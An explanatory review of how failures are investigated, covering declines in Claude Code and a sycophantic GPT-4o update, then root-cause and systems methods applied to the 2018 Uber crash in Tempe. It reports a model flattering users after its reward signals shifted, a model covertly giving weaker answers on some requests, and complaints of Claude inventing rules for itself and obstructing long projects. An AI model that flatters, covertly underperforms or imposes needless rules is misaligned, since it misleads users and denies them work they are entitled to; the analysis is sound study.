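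One of them was deliberate, so a reviewer looking only for bugs would have missed it. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does before it answers, because long delays had made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, the lower setting had slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. Anthropic told users about the change inside the product, but they complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed it on 7 April.

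The second, on 26 March, was a bug. Engineers wanted to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the code cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd decisions.

Replaying the messages from such a session would trigger this bug only if the engineers also recreated the pause. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

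The last change, on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt that told Claude to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, a method called *ablation*, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a drop of 3%, and they withdrew the line on 20 April. Anthropic did not publish the size of that evaluation or how many others it ran. When engineers test many lines on many evaluations, a few drops will appear by chance, so the 3% drop was reason enough to remove the line but is weaker evidence that the line explains the complaints.

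Anthropic also asked two of its models to review the faulty code from March. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. By then, the engineers already knew which change to show the models. The result would be more informative with a count of the false alarms that Opus 4.7 raises on sound code.

Users tend to blame the model in such cases. In *Don't Blame the LLM*, Vaughan (2026) describes a controlled study of coding agents in which Ben Sghaier, Li, Adams and Hassan attributed post-update declines to the surrounding software instead. The April postmortem fits that finding, but Anthropic's 2025 case shows why investigators should also check the servers.

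### When the cause lies in training: OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about mental health.

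OpenAI recognised the problem in two days, by Sunday 27 April, from users' feedback and internal signals. That night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. One likely reason for the speed is that the update changed the model for ChatGPT users generally, whereas Anthropic's faults had affected only some users.

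Restoring the old model showed that the April update was responsible, but not what in the update had gone wrong. In this kind of training, software scores the model's responses using several *reward signals* and adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

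To test the effect of a training change, engineers have to train another version of the model without it and compare the two, whereas they can simply delete a line from a prompt. Four changes can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and training a model for each may be too expensive. OpenAI's review reports no such comparison, and it calls its explanation an early assessment in which each change "may have played a part". The proposed mechanism is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than Anthropic had for the compiler fault.

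The evidence on the release decision is firmer, because OpenAI was describing what its own staff knew. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model despite the testers' unease because the other results were favourable, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

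Those numbers were also not fully independent of the update. The user trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on ratings of that kind. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of good advice would probably do well in such a trial.

Even in hindsight, a reviewer can't judge how much weight the testers' doubts deserved without knowing how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well, which OpenAI did not publish. OpenAI did commit to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good, and to adding sycophancy tests. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

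A later case shows how a training effect can build up without any test failing. From GPT-5.1 on, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, a habit that OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes to incentives in training. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, a safety researcher who kept seeing the words suggested that colleagues count them, and they found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit was mostly harmless, and once somebody had noticed it, it was easier to measure than sycophancy, which has no single word to count.

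### What an outsider cannot verify

Nobody outside these companies can repeat their tests. A customer can request the same model by name but cannot choose the server, the compiler or the other requests that the chip processes at the same time, all of which mattered in August 2025. Outsiders also have to accept the published percentages. Anthropic's postmortem gives the share of requests that went to the wrong server, but not how much worse the answers were or what harm the mistakes did to anyone. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compares OpenAI's statements on sycophancy with its actions, but it also relies on public information.

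Readers can at least check a company's documents against each other. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected models and, ten minutes later, reported no ongoing issues. But according to the postmortem, the routing fix had fully reached Anthropic's own platform by 16 September and Amazon's by 18 September. Anthropic published the postmortem on 17 September, so the 18 September date was either planned or added later. None of this suggests bad faith, but a reviewer who needs exact dates would have to see the deployment records.

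It is harder to check whether a company reduced quality on purpose. In the 2025 postmortem, Anthropic stated that it never does so because of demand, time of day or server load. No outsider can confirm this, and the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gave users some reason to wonder about hidden limits of another kind. By design, the model gave weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had disclosed this in a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said that it would make the limits visible.

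To a user, such a limit looks just like a fault. At a rate of 0.03%, someone sending random requests would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of encountering it once, although an AI researcher would encounter it far sooner. Suspicion of such limits has continued. In November 2026, Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reported complaints that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained it to sabotage work. He attributed some of the complaints to excessive caution, in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Users cannot test that explanation against the alternatives.

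They also cannot tell whether a company has found every fault. In October 2025 the team behind Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, investigated complaints of a decline. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found smaller faults and shifts in behaviour, but no single large cause. An outside developer, johnzfitch, writes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that the team missed a fault. He traced it to a security measure that ran whenever the program started and first reached users on 1 October, a month before the team published its findings. He reported the cause in January 2026, with a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day. This is his own account, and it does not establish how many of the original complaints the fault explains.

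He could do this because the program's code and change history are public. Users of a closed service have less information, but they can keep their own records. Maio's *Codex Got Better because Claude Code Got Weird* describes how Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 files from Claude Code sessions during the decline of 2026 and replaced a general impression that the tool had got worse with measurements of how its behaviour had changed. Such files can show when a tool began to act differently, but only Anthropic could match that date to a list of what its engineers had changed.

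## Root-cause analysis and the but-for test

Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating declines, so their engineers could look for a change that had caused them. Many accidents involve no such change and no broken part. In 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its software was working as designed. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the driving system reported no sensor or system failures.

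Investigators then have to decide which of the many conditions present that night count as causes. In *Root Cause Analysis*, Ladkin (2012) uses the term for the process engineers use to try to explain what caused an event. Root cause methods vary a great deal and give noticeably different answers about the Tempe crash.

### The crash in Tempe

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was following a test route at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with an experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

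| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, detects an unknown object | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle; no collision predicted | |
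| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; the system registers an emergency, and a one-second delay begins | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

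Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane. The designers had also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system could still have predicted the woman's path from her movement if it had classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did.

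Uber had added the one-second delay, known as *action suppression*, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if braking within set limits could still prevent the collision. Braking within those limits could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded the alert and planned to slow down gently.

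The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was on. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been using the car's control tablet, but its data showed she hadn't touched it. A camera recorded her throughout the trip. Supervisors rarely watched such recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched hers before the crash. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee had sat beside the operator to note unusual events. Uber dropped that role after the tablet made note-taking easier. This let it run more cars.

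### Five Whys

In the *Five Whys*, a team writes down a problem, asks why it happened, then asks why that answer is true, and so on about five times. Here are two ways to do it for Tempe:

| | Starting with the operator | Starting with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the car hit the pedestrian? | The operator did not brake | The software did not brake |
| Why? | She was looking at her phone | It registered the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact |
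| Why? | She had grown complacent about the system | It discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions |
| Why? | Uber did little to keep operators attentive | The design linked those positions to a classification that kept changing |
| Why? | Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency | Uber had not adequately managed the risk of such limitations |

A team that stops at the second answer on the left will blame the operator and perhaps dismiss her, but the next operator will have the same car and the same task. Even all ten answers leave out the disabled Volvo braking system and the missing second employee, because each time the team accepts one answer, it drops the others.

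Lean Blog's *The 5 Whys Only Work When They're Sequential, Not Scattershot* (2009) defends the method by attributing its failures to users, who often ask five loosely related questions instead of basing each question on the last answer. Both chains above follow that rule, yet one leads to better supervision and the other to new software. A team could draw several chains, but the method gives it no way to tell which ones are missing.

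The World Health Organization and many health care bodies promote the Five Whys. Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, argues that its popularity is not the result of evidence that it works. According to ECRI's *Should We Be Asking “Why Aren’t We Questioning This Method?* (2017), he also objects that it relies on off-the-cuff deduction instead of observation, and that the number of whys is arbitrary. Even NHS England and NHS Improvement, in their guide to the method, *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022), recommend it only for a "very superficial review" and consider it unsuitable as a key technique for safety incidents in complex systems.

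### A fault tree

A *fault tree* starts with the harm and works down through everything that could produce it. Where several things must all go wrong, the analyst joins them with an AND. Where any one of them is enough, the analyst uses an OR. A simple tree for Tempe looks like this:

- The car hits the pedestrian if she is in its path AND all three of these happen:
  - Uber's system does not brake in time, because its sensors miss her OR it predicts her path too late OR the brakes fail.
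  - Volvo's system does not brake in time, because it is off OR it fails to detect her.
  - The operator does not brake in time, because she is looking away OR she cannot see the pedestrian OR she reacts too slowly.

The tree covers every layer of protection, so it now includes Volvo's disabled braking. Investigators can then cross out the causes that the evidence rules out. The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and a mechanical inspection found no fault in the brakes. To test visibility, police returned to the site at the same hour with the same car, and the driver saw a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away. The test was easier than the real situation, because the driver was going only 5 mph and knew what to look for. But NTSB investigators who attended judged that the streetlights lit the pedestrian's path well enough.

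#### Shared causes

Analysts also use fault trees to calculate how likely a failure is. Suppose that a model fails with probability 0.01 and that its monitor misses one failure in ten. If the two are independent, the probability of a failure that nobody catches is

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now suppose those failures all come from a bad data feed that the monitor also uses, so the monitor misses every one. The probability is then 0.01, ten times higher.

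The feed need not cause every failure to matter. If it causes a fifth of them, and the monitor still misses one in ten of the rest, the probability is

0.01 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.0028.

That is nearly three times the independent figure, and the feed accounts for about 70% of it.

An analyst can find a cause shared by the model and its monitor by giving it the same label wherever it appears in the fault tree. If *F* is a bad feed, *A* is any other fault in the model and *M* is any other fault in the monitor, then an uncaught failure needs (*A* OR *F*) AND (*M* OR *F*). This simplifies to *F* OR (*A* AND *M*), so a bad feed is enough by itself. An analyst who draws the bad feed as two separate boxes, one under the model and one under the monitor, will wrongly conclude that two things have to go wrong.

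The layers in Tempe also depended on one another. Turning on Uber's system disabled Volvo's. The operator's attention depended on how reliable the software was, because people get worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving.

Suppose that Uber's software missed one hazard in 1,000, Volvo's braking missed one in ten of those, and the operator missed one in ten of what remained. If the layers were independent, one hazard in 100,000 would get past all three. But with Volvo's braking off and the operator missing every hazard that arose while she was looking down, which was 34% of the time, about one in 3,000 would get through. The 34% is the only real figure here, but an engineer who assumed independence could have underestimated the risk by a similar amount.

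A fault tree has no natural way to show a sequence of events, such as the repeated loss of the pedestrian's earlier positions. It also treats braking as something that either happened or didn't, although a car that brakes late may hit someone at a survivable speed. A fault tree is also limited to the failures that analysts thought to include.

### Why-Because Analysis

*Why-Because Analysis* adds a rule for accepting causes. Investigators list the facts, choose the event they want to explain and draw an arrow to it from each of its causes, then do the same for each cause. Every arrow has to pass the *but-for test*, which means the effect could not have happened without the cause. RVS, the Bielefeld research group behind the method, takes the test from the philosopher David Lewis, who credited David Hume.

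Applied to some of the facts from Tempe, the test gives these results:

| Factor | What would probably have happened without it | A cause of the collision? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator looking at her phone | An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond | Very likely |
| Volvo's braking switched off | The car would have missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 simulations, and hit her at under 10 mph in the others | Probably |
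| One-second delay | The alert and gradual slowdown would have come one second earlier | Probably not by itself |
| Discarded positions | A later version of the software braked in time, but it contained several changes | Unclear |
| No second employee | A colleague might have seen the pedestrian or discouraged the use of the phone | Unclear |
| One broken streetlight | The road was bright enough without it | No |

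The evidence for these answers varies in quality. Volvo ran the 20 simulations itself and assumed that its sensors worked ideally. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided some independent support by restaging the crash with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. The new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake within half a second. But by then Uber had stopped discarding earlier positions, allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, removed the delay and made other changes. To find out which changes mattered, Uber's engineers would have had to test them separately, as Anthropic's engineers did with the lines of its system prompt.

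Removing only the delay would probably not have prevented the collision, even though the delay was the most striking flaw in Uber's design. When the system registered the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, braking within its limits could no longer prevent a collision. Without the delay, it would therefore have sounded the alert and slowed gently right away, as it actually did a second later. The operator would have had about as much time to react as she had after looking up on her own, and in that time she only began to turn the wheel.

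Suppose that Uber had also let the system brake as hard as its limits allowed. Those limits let deceleration build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so in 1.2 seconds the car would have lost roughly

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second,

or 8 mph. It would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39. Investigators therefore have to specify exactly what they are removing and what stays in place. They also have to specify the effect, since a factor that fails the test for the collision might pass it for the death.

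Some factors are too vague for the but-for test. The NTSB traced several of Uber's failings to an "inadequate safety culture", but nobody can say whether a better one would have prevented the crash. Investigators can answer the question, at least roughly, if they replace "a better safety culture" with something specific, such as "a supervisor who watched an hour of each operator's video every week".

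The but-for test also does not rank causes. The operator's phone use and the disabled braking both seem to pass it, but the board, perhaps for good reasons, named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board included the disabled braking in its findings but did not name it in the statement of probable cause.

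Such omissions can shape what the public learns about an accident. *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, by Ladkin and Loer, gives the example of the 1979 crash of a DC-10 airliner in Chicago, which did not involve AI. They found that the official probable cause left out a factor that appeared in the body of the report, and that this affected public discussion of the crash.

### When two causes are each enough

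Uber kept Volvo's braking system off for two reasons: a radar problem and a conflict over the brakes. If Uber had solved only one, the other would probably still have kept the system off. Neither reason therefore passes the but-for test, although together they explain the decision. Before Uber could leave Volvo's system on after the crash, it had to change its radars' frequency and work with Volvo on priority for the brakes.

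The same thing can happen when two monitors both fail, depending on how engineers connected them. If either monitor could have stopped the harm alone, both failures pass the test, because repairing either would have prevented the harm. But to avoid false alarms, engineers sometimes require both monitors to signal a problem before a system is shut down. If both fail in that design, neither failure passes, because repairing one would still have left the other blocking the shutdown. An investigator who relied on the but-for test alone would have to conclude that neither failure caused the harm.

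Legal scholars and computer scientists have proposed definitions of *actual causation*, meaning what caused a particular event, to deal with such cases. Under the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed, a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. An investigator looks for a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm and checks whether it would still be enough without the factor in question. Here, the hazard, the rule that both monitors must agree and the first monitor's failure are together enough to produce the harm. The hazard and the rule are not enough without that failure, so it counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second monitor's failure.

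Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl start from equations that describe how each part of a system depends on the others. For the two monitors,

shutdown = first works AND second works.

Suppose two monitors fail, and either failure alone is enough to allow the harm. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of causation lets an investigator change other parts of the situation, within limits, before testing a factor. If the investigator assumes the second monitor works, repairing the first prevents the harm, so the first monitor's failure is a cause. Halpern's revised 2015 definition lets investigators hold other parts fixed only as they actually were. The second monitor then stays broken, and repairing the first doesn't prevent the harm. Under this definition, neither failure is a cause by itself, but the two together are a cause, and each is part of that cause.

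Holding facts fixed also helps in the common case where a backup would have caused the same harm. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose, and the hospital's backup model would have recommended the same dose if the main model had crashed. The main model fails the but-for test because the patient would have received the dose anyway. But if the investigator holds fixed the fact that nobody used the backup, a correct recommendation from the main model would have spared the patient, so the main model's error is the cause.

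Although these definitions give more sensible answers about what caused the harm, the but-for test is still the right one for choosing a repair. It correctly predicts that fixing only one of the two monitors would achieve nothing. The definitions also depend on equations the investigator has to write, so two investigators who describe the same system differently can reach different conclusions.

### Excess harm without identifiable victims

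In Tempe everyone knew who had died. When a system raises the risk for many people, investigators may know that it caused harm without knowing whom it harmed. Suppose that 120 patients had bad outcomes, and that comparisons of the kind reviewers use to measure excess harm suggest 80 would have had them without the system. The *attributable share* is

(120 − 80) / 120 = 1/3.

The system caused a third of the 120 bad outcomes if the same patients would have had 80 without it and it never prevented one. If it harmed 60 patients and saved 20 others, the total would still be 120, but it would have caused half of them. The 40 extra cases are therefore the smallest number of patients it could have harmed. Even if the 80 is exact, chance variation in the count of 120 gives the one-third estimate a range of about 19% to 43%.

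No record in the count shows which patients belong to the third. If nothing distinguishes the patients, there is a one-in-three chance that the system harmed any given one. A court that required each patient to show that the system more likely than not caused their harm could reject all 120 claims on these figures, although the system had harmed at least 40 people.

Breaking the outcomes down by subgroup can help. Suppose that 70 of the bad outcomes came from patients scanned on one older machine, where 30 were expected, and that the other 50 match the expected number. The excess share among the 70 is then 40 / 70, or 57%. As with any subgroup, the investigator needs a reason to single out that machine before looking at the counts. The investigator still can't tell from this figure which of the 70 patients the failure harmed.

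### The case against root-cause analysis

Much of the criticism of root-cause analysis comes from hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits American health care organisations, has required it for serious incidents since 1995, according to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) criticises the search for a single root cause and the weak remedies that often follow.

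Later work on mental health care repeats the first complaint. The review *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations* found that over 80% of the literature treated root-cause analysis as the dominant approach. Critics object that the name implies a single cause at the start of a linear chain of events. Some consider the method a poor fit for rare, complex events such as suicide. The review also cites praise for the method as a systematic response that directs attention to shared learning without seeming threatening.

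Defenders reply that the method never required a single cause. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, a study of long-term care, used it on the assumption that several causes combine to produce a critical event. Mira Solves, Carrillo and colleagues (2019), in *Root Cause?*, also accept that many incidents have more than one cause and argue that remote causes matter as much as immediate ones. The defenders are right about the better methods, since a fault tree or a Why-Because graph can include dozens of causes. The criticism therefore applies mainly to the Five Whys and to organisations that want a one-line summary.

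Weak remedies are a more serious problem, because they can follow even a good analysis. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* cites research by Kellogg and colleagues, who found that hospitals most often responded with training and policy reminders, and rarely redesigned a process. Uber responded similarly before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. After finding that many violations through infrequent checks, Uber should have asked whether anyone could do that job attentively for hours. It is fair to blame managers rather than the method for such responses, but an analysis that ends with a person's mistake makes them easier to choose.

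Another objection is that the but-for test relies on counterfactual reasoning, which Johan Bergström of Lund University lists among the traps of accident investigation in a video discussed in TapRooT's *Three Accident Investigation Traps*. TapRooT, which sells a root-cause method, answers that investigators can avoid the trap by using its charts properly. The risk is greatest when investigators already know the outcome. Appicharla (2024) applies organisational models to the Tempe crash in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* and warns that people who know the outcome overestimate what they would have foreseen.

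For example, an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. But the NTSB also concluded from decades of research that humans are very poor at watching automation for failures, so Uber could not have made its cars safe by demanding attention. A more useful counterfactual is a change that somebody could have made, such as installing a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. Uber installed one after the crash.

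Leveson, who co-wrote the study of the Therac-25, has a broader objection, which *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) summarises. She argues that investigators who look for chains of events tend to isolate technical faults and operators' errors and overlook the conditions that produced both. A Why-Because graph can include such conditions, but only if investigators can say what would have happened without them. That is fairly easy for a switched-off brake but much harder for the pressure to run more cars with fewer people.

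## Accident models that include people and organisations

Pressure to run more cars with fewer people is hard to place in a chain of events. Safety researchers have therefore developed accident models (general accounts of how accidents happen) that cover managers, regulators and working conditions as well as the people and machines at the scene. The model investigators choose affects where they look and what they recommend.

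### Four models, from the simplest to the most ambitious

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of *Swiss cheese*. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason distinguished two kinds of failure, as Appicharla explains. *Active failures* are acts by people at the front line, such as an operator looking away, and their effects are immediate. *Latent failures* are earlier decisions, often by designers or managers, that may do no harm for years.

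Investigators can apply this idea with HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme, which sorts failures into unsafe acts, their preconditions, supervision and organisational influences. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied HFACS and seven other methods to the Tempe crash. They put the operator's phone use under unsafe acts, the Volvo's disabled automatic braking under preconditions, and the operator's workload under supervision. Fixed categories make it easier to compare many accidents, but the original scheme has no category for regulators. Kroll and colleagues object that the Swiss cheese model treats failures as random. In Tempe the failures were linked, because turning on Uber's driving system switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking.

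In Jens Rasmussen's *AcciMap*, from 1997, investigators arrange the people and organisations that influenced safety in levels, up to government, and draw arrows between the decisions that contributed to the accident. Rasmussen thought that people at every level adapt to pressures of cost and workload. Each decision can be reasonable from the decision-maker's position while the organisation as a whole drifts towards danger. An AcciMap is a static diagram, so it cannot show this drift.

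In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson treats safety as a problem of control and sets out her accident model, *STAMP* (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, the people, organisations and machines that keep a system safe form its control structure, and accidents happen when that structure fails to enforce a limit on the system's behaviour. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) separates this theory from the two methods built on it: STPA, for finding hazards during development, and *CAST* (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), for investigating accidents.

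Erik Hollnagel's *FRAM*, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, starts from normal work. Investigators describe the functions a system must perform, how much each varies from day to day, and how they depend on one another. They then look for ordinary variations that combined to cause harm. For example, an operator might always glance down for a few seconds, and software might always take a few seconds to classify some objects, without causing harm until both happen at once.

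| Model | What investigators put in | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss cheese, through HFACS | Failures found in the accident records | A list of failures sorted by level |
| AcciMap | Actors at each level, and what they did or failed to do | A map of decisions and their influence on one another |
| STAMP, through CAST | The hazard, and who was supposed to control it | A diagram of commands and feedback, with reasons for each controller's decisions |
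| FRAM | The functions of normal work and how they vary | A network of variations that combined |

FRAM is the most ambitious because it requires knowledge of the many days when nothing went wrong, which accident files rarely contain. When Stanton and colleagues applied it to the Tempe crash, they found that 7 of 13 functions had not performed as safe operation required. Most of those were simple failures, such as the operator not watching the road, so we learn little about FRAM's main idea from this analysis.

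### CAST, applied to the Tempe crash

*Air Accident Analysis with AI* (Fowler, Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior, 2025) sets out the steps of CAST from Leveson's 2019 handbook. The NTSB's findings provide most of the facts needed to apply those steps to the Tempe crash.

#### Define the loss and the hazard

The loss was the pedestrian's death. The hazard was a car driving towards a person when neither the software nor the operator was about to stop it. From the hazard, investigators derive a *safety constraint*, a condition the system must always meet. Here the constraint might be that whenever a test car drives itself, the software or the operator must be able to stop it for a person in its path, wherever that person is crossing.

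Investigators then list the events without assigning blame and turn them into questions. For example, they replace "The operator failed to watch the road" with "What was she looking at, and how could Uber have known?"

#### Draw the control structure

| Controller | What it controlled | What was missing from its feedback |
|---|---|---|
| State and federal government | Whether and how companies could test | Any required assessment of the risks of testing |
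| Uber's managers | Staffing, training and the phone rule | Regular review of the recordings of operators |
| Uber's engineers | When the software would brake | Evidence that operators were ready to take over |
| Operator | Brakes and steering, in an emergency | A warning when the software first registered an emergency |
| Driving software | The car's speed and direction | The pedestrian's earlier positions, which it had discarded |

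A full diagram would also show the commands that pass down from each controller and the information that should come back up.

#### Ask why each action made sense

Investigators work up from the bottom of the structure and ask why decisions seemed right to the people who made them.

The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. According to Stanton and colleagues, operators worked eight-hour shifts alone in the car. It's understandable that someone in that position would come to trust the software. But investigators cannot rely only on her account of what she was thinking, because she said she had been using the car's tablet and its data showed she had not.

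The engineers had reason to fear false alarms, since unnecessary hard braking can also cause a crash. Their one-second delay made sense if an attentive operator was ready to act, but the operator got no warning when the delay began.

Managers saw the second employee's job as noting unusual events, so the position seemed unnecessary once a tablet made that easier. The job description did not mention that this person also watched the road and could discourage the operator from picking up a phone.

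California had revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in a dispute over permits, and Arizona's governor encouraged the company to test in his state. Stanton and colleagues think he probably did so because he expected economic growth. In 2019, the NTSB found that the third version of NHTSA's federal guidance on automated vehicles still gave no means of evaluating a driving system.

#### Look at the structure as a whole

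Most of these decisions are defensible individually, but the engineers relied on an attentive operator while the managers made it harder for her to stay attentive. Somebody had to compare the two decisions, and the NTSB found that Uber's group had no way to assess risks and no staff with a background in safety management.

Information also didn't reach the engineers who could have used it. When managers caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, they treated it as a disciplinary matter. The engineers could have used the same figure as evidence that the operators their design depended on were often not watching.

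#### Recommend changes

Recommendations should repair the control structure, so that the next operator and the next version of the software are also safer. For Tempe they might include:

- Warn the operator as soon as the software registers an emergency, or keeps changing its classification of an object ahead.
- Measure operators' attention on every trip, and give the results to the engineers as well as to supervisors.
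- Before anyone removes or disables a safeguard, have a named person check which other safeguards depend on it.
- Require companies to show the state how they do these things before they test on public roads.

### The AcciMap of the same crash

Stanton and colleagues' AcciMap has eight levels, from international influences down to equipment and surroundings, and includes 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events. The researchers derived 21 possible recommendations from it. Ten are for standards, laws or permits, or for enforcing them. Others include putting two drivers in each car with dual controls, leaving the Volvo's safety systems on, locking phones in the glovebox, and fencing off the part of the central reservation that looked like a crossing.

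The 21 recommendations are broader than the CAST list. A CAST analyst who concentrated on Uber could easily overlook the fence, which might protect pedestrians from ordinary cars too. But none of the 21 is specifically about changing how Uber's software tracks people or monitoring whether its operators are watching the road. An AcciMap can include missing feedback if the analyst thinks of it, whereas CAST requires the analyst to ask about it for every controller.

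Stanton and colleagues worked from a preliminary report and news coverage, before the NTSB published its final report, so the comparison isn't fair. Their own, much shorter CAST analysis found mainly failures of control rather than feedback. The later evidence about unwatched recordings and discarded positions makes feedback look more important.

Two of their recommendations also show how much these methods depend on accurate facts. They recommended better street lighting, but the NTSB later judged the lighting sufficient. They also recommended leaving the Volvo's braking on, because they believed Uber had disabled it to avoid erratic driving. If the reason was instead the technical conflict that Uber and Volvo described to the NTSB, Uber could not have followed the recommendation until engineers had fixed the conflict. Drawing a factor on a map doesn't test whether it contributed to the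 crash, so investigators still need the but-for test and the physical evidence.

### A misleading dashboard as faulty feedback

STAMP's most useful idea for explaining a failure that monitoring missed is the *process model*, which is what a controller, human or machine, believes about the current state of the system it controls. According to Dobbe, control requires a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the system, and a model of how the system behaves. A controller whose observations are wrong can do harm even if it follows its instructions perfectly.

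Leveson distinguishes four kinds of error a controller can make: acting unsafely, failing to act, acting at the wrong time, and acting for too long or too short a time. Cases known from other parts of a review include examples of all four.

| Case | Process model | Actual state | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 operator at Tyler | The patient has had too little radiation | He has had a massive overdose | Unsafe action: she presses "P" |
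| Power operators in Ohio | The lines are working | Three major lines have failed | No action |
| Uber's software in Tempe | The object will stay out of the car's path | A pedestrian is walking into it | Action too late |
| Azure's data-assigning software | The storage server has room | It is nearly full | Action continued too long: more data |

The Ohio, Tyler and Azure failures each involved a software fault. But in Tempe the software worked as designed, and the health-cost program predicted costs accurately. A search for broken parts would have found nothing in either system. An investigator using STAMP would ask what assumptions each controller acted on and where those assumptions came from.

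An investigator can take each reading on the dashboard and list every system state that could have produced it. At Tyler, a display of 6 monitor units could mean that the dose was low or that the beam had saturated the detector. If a reading fits both a safe state and a dangerous one, operators need another source of information to tell the two states apart, and training staff cannot replace that source.

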